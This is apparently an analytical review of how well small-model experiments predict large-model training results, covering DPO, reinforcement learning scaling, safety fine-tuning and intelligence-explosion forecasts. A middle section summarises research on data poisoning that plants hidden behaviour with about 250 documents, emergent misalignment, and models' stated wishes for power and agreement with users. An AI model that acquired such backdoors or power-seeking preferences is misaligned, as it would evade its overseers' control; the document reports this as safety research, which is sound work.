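Much of the reversal seems to come from the marking, though. An answer counts only if it has the required format, which is why the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scores 10.7 per cent instead of the 62.9 per cent it gets under more lenient marking. At 7 billion parameters, lenient marking would raise supervised fine-tuning by 3.9 points to 80.3 per cent and lower SimPO by 4.9 points to 80.9 per cent, removing almost all of SimPO's 9-point lead. Li also used one learning rate for the main comparison, which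 may not have suited all the methods equally well.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, used DPO to train models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trying many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They rated the models' chat answers on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses in paired comparisons into points. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination was 295 points above the worst, while the whole improvement from DPO was 176 points. The worst combinations left the model below its starting point, so a developer who tried only one of those would conclude that DPO does harm.

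The developer also could not safely copy the settings from a smaller model. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine combinations tested at all five sizes by chat quality at each size. The rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters agreed, with a correlation of 0.70, and those at 4, 8 and 14 billion also agreed with one another. But settings that worked well on the two smaller models tended to work badly on the three larger ones, and all six correlations between the two groups were negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. Each combination had only one run, so the individual correlations are uncertain, but the pattern is hard to explain by chance alone.

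A partial run of the target model was a better guide than a smaller model. Across all eleven benchmarks combined, the combination that led after 30 per cent of a 4-billion-parameter run was also the best at the end, while the combination chosen at 1.7 billion was the worst of the nine. However, early rankings were less reliable for larger models, as their correlation with the final ranking fell from 0.85 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.63 at 14 billion.

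Held-out loss, the main measure in pretraining research, correlated only weakly with the benchmark rankings (between 0.10 and 0.18 when the team pooled all sizes). Even a scaling law that perfectly predicted a large model's DPO loss would therefore be a poor way to choose its settings.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training examples in planned stages. On unfamiliar prompts, the staged version's rate of harmful responses was lower by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. The gap grew because the rate rose with size under standard DPO but stayed between 2 and 8 per cent under the staged version. A test at 1.7 billion parameters alone would have greatly understated the benefit at 8 billion. However, settings may also explain part of this result, since the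 largest models tested might have needed different DPO settings, and there was only one run per size.

### Speed and ceiling in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts maths problems, receives a reward when its answer is right, and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on finding out how performance changes as this training continues. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at 1,000 held-out problems that succeed. Because the pass rate cannot exceed 1, they used an S-shaped curve in place of a power law:

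$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the initial pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling it approaches with extensive training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The formula separates how good a method can get from how fast it gets there.

A method with a low ceiling can lead for a long time. In an invented example, two methods both start from a pass rate of 0.20 and have $B = 1$. The quick method has a ceiling of 0.50 and takes 1,000 hours of processor time to make half its gain. The slow method has a ceiling of 0.65 but takes 4,000 hours to make half its gain.

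| Hours of training | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 20,000 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

A team that compares two training setups for 1,000 hours could pick the one that does worse in a long run. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches led at first but later fell behind larger ones. Letting the model generate 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the performance it could eventually reach.

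Other choices, such as how to normalize the rewards, mainly changed the speed. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so a difference that small between recipes may not mean much. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision made a much larger difference, raising the ceiling of an early version of the recipe from 0.52 to 0.61.

The remedy is to fit the curve and compare ceilings, but this works only once a run has gone far enough. When $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula reduces to

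$$R(C) - R_0 \approx (A-R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

With $B = 1$, doubling both the total gain $A - R_0$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ leaves this expression unchanged. A fast method with a low ceiling can therefore have the same early curve as a slow method with a high one. More precise early measurements will not distinguish them, so the team has to keep training until the curve begins to bend.

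Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts by fitting a curve to the first 8,000 hours of a run and predicting the next 8,000. In their longest run, they used the first 50,000 hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's training to predict its pass rate up to 100,000 hours. The results closely followed the predicted curve. But these forecasts extrapolate by a factor of two, whereas developers have extended scaling laws for pretraining by factors of a hundred or more.

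### From a longer run to a larger model

Those forecasts hold the model fixed and extend its training. A developer who tests a method on a small model needs a different extrapolation, because a larger model has its own starting performance, rate of improvement and ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. The same kind of curve fitted well, but they had to fit it to Scout's own early results. Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. The researchers left it to future work to find laws that connect different model sizes.

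In one comparison, removing the higher-precision calculation from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model's results, but it made the larger model, Scout, perform worse. A team that tested only the smaller model might have dropped the calculation as unnecessary.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a paper they revised in April 2026, tested the move to a larger model directly. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems and measured the share of test problems that each still got wrong, $L$. For a model of size $N$, they found

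$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N) \qquad\qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

The slope $k$ measures how efficiently a model learns. It rises with model size but levels off. A model with $N_0$ parameters has half the maximum efficiency, one twice as large has two thirds, and one four times as large has four fifths. The law, fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters, accurately predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. The same form also fitted Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

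This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can follow a regular pattern across model sizes. But for a new size, the formula gives only the slope of the line. It has no rule for the height, $E(N)$, which can decide which model is ahead. With equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model at first did better than the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps. All the runs used one learning algorithm, so the experiment does not show whether one algorithm's advantage over another at small sizes would hold at large ones.

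Side effects may not carry over either. In the same experiments, training on maths steadily improved the models on other maths tests but made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Tests on small models alone would not have revealed this decline.

Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate forecasts for training with up to 100 times more compute in two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. But in Craftax the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, so a good overall trend could still lead to a poor choice of model size at a particular compute budget.

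### Safety training and harmful data

This question matters particularly in safety research, because experiments on harmful behaviour often use small models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many harmful pretraining documents it takes to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for larger models, and found that about 250 documents were enough at every size.

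That was 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. A developer who measured the share at 600 million parameters and assumed it stays constant would expect the largest model to withstand up to about 5,400 such documents, which is over 20 times too many. The effect carries over almost perfectly when measured by the number of documents, but very badly when measured by their share of the tokens. An experiment at one small size could not have shown which measure to use.

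Some harmful effects of fine-tuning hardly appear in small models. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the severity of this effect correlated with model size at 0.67, and that the effect was consistent only in models above 200 billion parameters. A safeguard against it would be hard to test on a small model that seldom shows it.

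O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried one such safeguard on models with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they trained each model on documents explaining that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice inside that context and tested it outside. At 120 billion parameters, the safeguard cut the rate of risky advice by an average of 31.5 percentage points and the rate of broader misbehaviour by about 20 points. It did not work reliably at 30 billion. At 550 billion, it reduced the broader misbehaviour but did not notably reduce the risky advice.

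The method worked best at the size where O'Brien and colleagues had tuned it, so tuning may well explain the difference between sizes. The amount of data alone made a considerable difference at 120 billion parameters, where 300 million tokens of the special documents worked better than 1.8 billion. The team did not repeat the tuning at the other two sizes, so, as in the dispute over Muon, we cannot tell how much of the change comes from size itself.

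Some benefits also lasted as models grew. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text gave the lowest rate of successful attacks at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Training only after pretraining was less effective, but it improved quickly with size on a related test, classifying content as safe or unsafe. The advantage of intervening during pretraining might therefore shrink in much larger models.

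Comparisons between released models need care because the models differ in more than size. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), larger chat models learned harmful behaviour from reinforcement learning less than small ones did. But two 7-billion-parameter models that had not been through safety training behaved much like the smallest chat models, which suggests that safety training, rather than size, protected the larger chat models.

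Canale avoided some of this difficulty by applying the same corrective recipe to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale registered the predictions and analysis in advance, and measured the compute needed to bring an unwanted behaviour below a fixed rate. The compute needed to correct false answers to trick questions hardly changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05), while the compute needed to correct risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power, grew as size to the power 0.48. Larger models needed fewer examples for both corrections, though each example took more compute.

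The frequency of a behaviour was a poor predictor of how hard it was to correct. Before correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated opinion rose from 61 per cent in the smallest model to 96 per cent in the largest. Yet in two of three runs, the largest model needed only 128 to 256 examples to bring the rate down to the target.

The exponents themselves rose with size. When Canale left out the models below 3 billion parameters, the exponent for false answers went from −0.05 to 0.18 and the one for risky preferences from 0.48 to 0.71. These later fits were exploratory and have wide margins of error, but there is a simple reason to expect such a rise. Suppose the total effort $B$ is a sum of several parts, each with its own power law:

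$$B(N) = \sum_i a_i N^{\alpha_i} \qquad\qquad \frac{d\ln B}{d\ln N} = \sum_i w_i\,\alpha_i$$

The slope on a logarithmic plot is an average of the exponents, weighted by each part $i$'s share $w_i$ of the total effort. As models grow, the share of the part with the largest exponent grows too, so the slope rises towards that exponent.

In an invented example, the effort of making a model safe has two parts, 90 units that grow as $N^{0.2}$ and 10 units that grow as $N^{1.2}$, where $N$ is model size relative to the small models. Among small models, the total grows roughly as $N^{0.30}$, and extending that trend to a model 100 times larger predicts about 400 units. The true total is about 2,740, almost seven times as much. If real safety effort adds up in this way, estimates from small models will tend to be too low, even when the developer has measured those models accurately.

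## What does this mean for forecasts of AI progress?

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and forecasters disagree about how much this will speed up progress. One reason is that nobody outside the leading companies knows how large an experiment has to be to show whether a training change will help a large model. If developers can predict this reliably from small models, progress depends mainly on ideas and labour, and AI can supply both. But if they have to test each change near full size, compute limits progress, however many ideas AI produces.

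### Ten large tests or ten thousand small ones

Suppose a developer has enough research compute each year for ten full-size training runs, and already has a baseline to compare them with. It can test ten changes at full size, or 10,000 using a thousandth of the compute for each. If it tests only at full size, an AI system that produces a hundred times as many ideas is of little use, except for choosing ten better changes to test.

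The figure of 10,000 is too high, because a fair test also requires tuning. If each change must be tried with 100 combinations of settings, the same compute is enough to test only 100 changes at small scale.

In practice, developers mix small and larger tests. Suppose a developer ignores tuning and spends half its compute on 5,000 tests at a thousandth of full size and the other half on 50 follow-up tests at a tenth. Suppose also that one idea in a hundred helps at full size, and that the small tests pass 80 per cent of the useful ideas and 5 per cent of the useless ones. Then 40 useful and about 248 useless ideas pass. The developer can follow up only 50 of these roughly 288 ideas, so it confirms about 7 useful changes.

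With better experimental work, the small test could pass only 0.5 per cent of useless ideas, and the developer would then confirm about 31 useful changes with the same compute. Labour can replace compute in this way only up to a point, because even a small test that passed no useless ideas would leave only 40 useful ones to find. To find more than 40, the developer needs better ideas, a small test that misses fewer useful ones, or more tests.

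### How far can labour replace compute?

The dispute is mostly about a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves the algorithms behind AI, the improved AI does this faster, and progress accelerates without more hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025) set out both sides in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Extra labour might make up for scarce compute, because researchers can choose their experiments better, design them more carefully and run them at smaller scale. Sceptics reply that ideas eventually need tests that use a lot of compute, so extra labour achieves less and less.

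In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms $A$ improves at the rate

$$\dot A = \theta A^{\phi} F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $L$ is labour (human or AI) and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve, and $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. $F$ combines compute and labour, and its main parameter is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other.

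The table shows how much $F$ grows if labour increases and compute doesn't, giving the two inputs equal weight:

| $\sigma$ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, so an explosion requires $\phi$ above 1. In that case a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce one too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion requires $\phi + \lambda$ above 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho examined whether the returns to research are that high. According to Whitfill and Wu, the three thought it possible but found the evidence imperfect and mixed. So even if $\sigma$ is above 1, a sceptic can still argue that ideas get harder to find too quickly for an explosion.

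Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If firms use far more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two inputs are good substitutes. Measured in raw compute, $\sigma$ came out at 2.58. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

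This time the estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. $\sigma$ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. The results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive.

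Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There were only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in the same year, which suggests a very different ratio, although the two sources divide up the spending differently. The estimate of 2.58 also fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

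In the model, $x$ measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can extrapolate accurately from experiments at a thousandth of frontier compute, $x$ is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed $x$ changes neither their estimate of $\sigma$ nor the conditions for an explosion. If labour and experiments are complements, reliable experiments at that scale raise the ceiling on research effort a thousandfold but don't remove it. The ceiling would keep rising only if AI kept getting better at learning about large models from small ones.

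On a ladder like Beam's, moving a comparison from 6 billion active parameters down to half a billion, about the smallest useful size, would cut its compute by a factor of 144. But $x$ differs greatly between interventions, and it may be close to 1 for a safeguard against a behaviour that appears consistently only in very large models.

### Gains that appear only with more compute

Forecasters often estimate whether an intelligence explosion is possible by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If this ratio, $r$, is above 1, each improvement makes the next come faster. But training runs grew enormously over the period the data cover, and some efficiency gains, above all the Transformer's over the LSTM, grew with the size of the runs. The ratio would therefore be lower if hardware stayed fixed.

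In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, accepts this objection but thinks it makes little difference. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the measured gain is about 3.3. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company uses the new algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. The old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of 2.5.

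On the logarithmic scale that growth rates use, 2.5 is about a quarter less than 3.3. That would lower an $r$ of 2 to 1.5, which changes nothing important, but it would lower an $r$ of 1.2 to 0.9, and the explosion would die out. Davidson's conclusion that the correction is small also depends on a guess that companies measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. A company that compared its current algorithms with those of five years ago would need a much larger correction. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would show how large the correction should be.

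Fixed hardware would also strengthen the case for small experiments in one respect. Target models have kept growing, so developers have kept extrapolating to sizes nobody had trained before. If training runs stopped growing, the size gap between proxy and target models would stay the same, and developers could learn from experience which small-scale results carry over.

Small-scale measurements of past progress have a similar weakness. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained the resulting models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and better model recipes gave a gain of 3.7. Patel and Han warn that the data gains might be smaller in large models. They also think many model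 changes were valuable mainly because they made larger runs workable, for example by keeping training stable. Experiments with 10¹⁹ operations capture almost none of that value.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has observed that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error, training models on different datasets and comparing them. If so, progress on data could speed up a lot. How much this would speed up progress in frontier models depends on whether comparisons between small models pick the right data for large ones, and the evidence on filtering suggests that they tend to favour filters that are too strict.

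### What the loss curves of late 2026 leave open

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 for models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the recipe stays the same and compute grows steadily, a scaling law predicts that the loss will fall more and more slowly. So the recipe improved, compute rose abruptly, or both.

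The chart cannot separate these explanations. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes that it showed training compute. Without that figure, nobody outside OpenAI can work out the compute-equivalent gain. The measurements are also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's held-out set is small, that the figures may not correct for GPT-4o's change of tokenizer, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. The post considers this possible but unlikely.

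*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a less dramatic explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused compute at once. This fits the flat stretch before the break, when GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If this is right, the steep stretch is partly catching up, and a poor guide to the future pace of progress.

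Even a perfect record of loss and compute would not show the scale at which OpenAI tested its ideas. Loss would fall in the same way as compute grew whether the company had tried thousands of changes on small models and found that most of the gains carried over, or had settled a few important questions with very large experiments.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like those in mathematics. The comparison is strongest if small experiments reliably predict results in large models. A computer can check a finished proof with relatively little compute, but testing an idea about pretraining requires a training run, which may have to be large.

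Jared Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which take compute. If training runs stay modest while research compute grows, a developer can run more experiments near full size, so progress might continue quickly even if small models were poor guides to large ones. However, Kaplan's remarks are equally consistent with developers running thousands of small experiments.

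Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan stresses. Many of the gains of the past two years came from that stage of training, where there is less evidence that results from small models carry over to large ones.

The research organisation METR examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and its findings might have shown how the leading companies test their ideas. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, citing the risk of helping other developers.

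METR attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the figure drops below 50 per cent once one counts the extra research compute that a company would buy to keep its faster researchers supplied. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Five times the labour speeds up progress by a factor of 2.4 if compute stays fixed, and by a factor of 5 if compute also increases fivefold. The formula is the middle case in the dispute, with $\sigma$ equal to 1. Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this formula.

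### Can AI get more out of each experiment?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI could get more out of scarce compute by choosing experiments better than people do. It has eight research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and training a small language model. The AI system under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so programming skill matters little. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard.

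Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that the experts needed 2.3 times as much compute to reach the same score. Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If a multiplier of 2.3 held at every scale, research compute worth ten full-size runs would achieve as much as 23 runs' worth.

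Other results in the study are less striking. Final scores, regardless of the compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress, the multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. A developer who judges a large model by a small one is in much the same position, because the small model's score is only a proxy for the large model's.

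The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from noise. The most successful experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. When the improvements being sought are worth only a few per cent of compute, testing without repeats would let many useless ideas through the first round.

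Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model. The model's probability that better research taste alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that, for the same gain in a model's general capability, the multiplier grows as much in frontier research as on their tasks.

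That assumption remains untested, because TasteVal scores each solution at the scale where the AI system developed it. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision, so 40 hours allows at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/700,000 of 10²⁶. An AI system could become excellent at improving models trained at this scale by finding changes that don't help at larger scales.

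A modified version of the benchmark could check for this by scoring each finished recipe on a training run with 100 times the compute. At the price Jaffe and Sherburn assume, $2.50 per processor-hour, a run of 4,000 processor-hours would cost $10,000, slightly more than the $9,123 they spent on an average attempt by a human expert.
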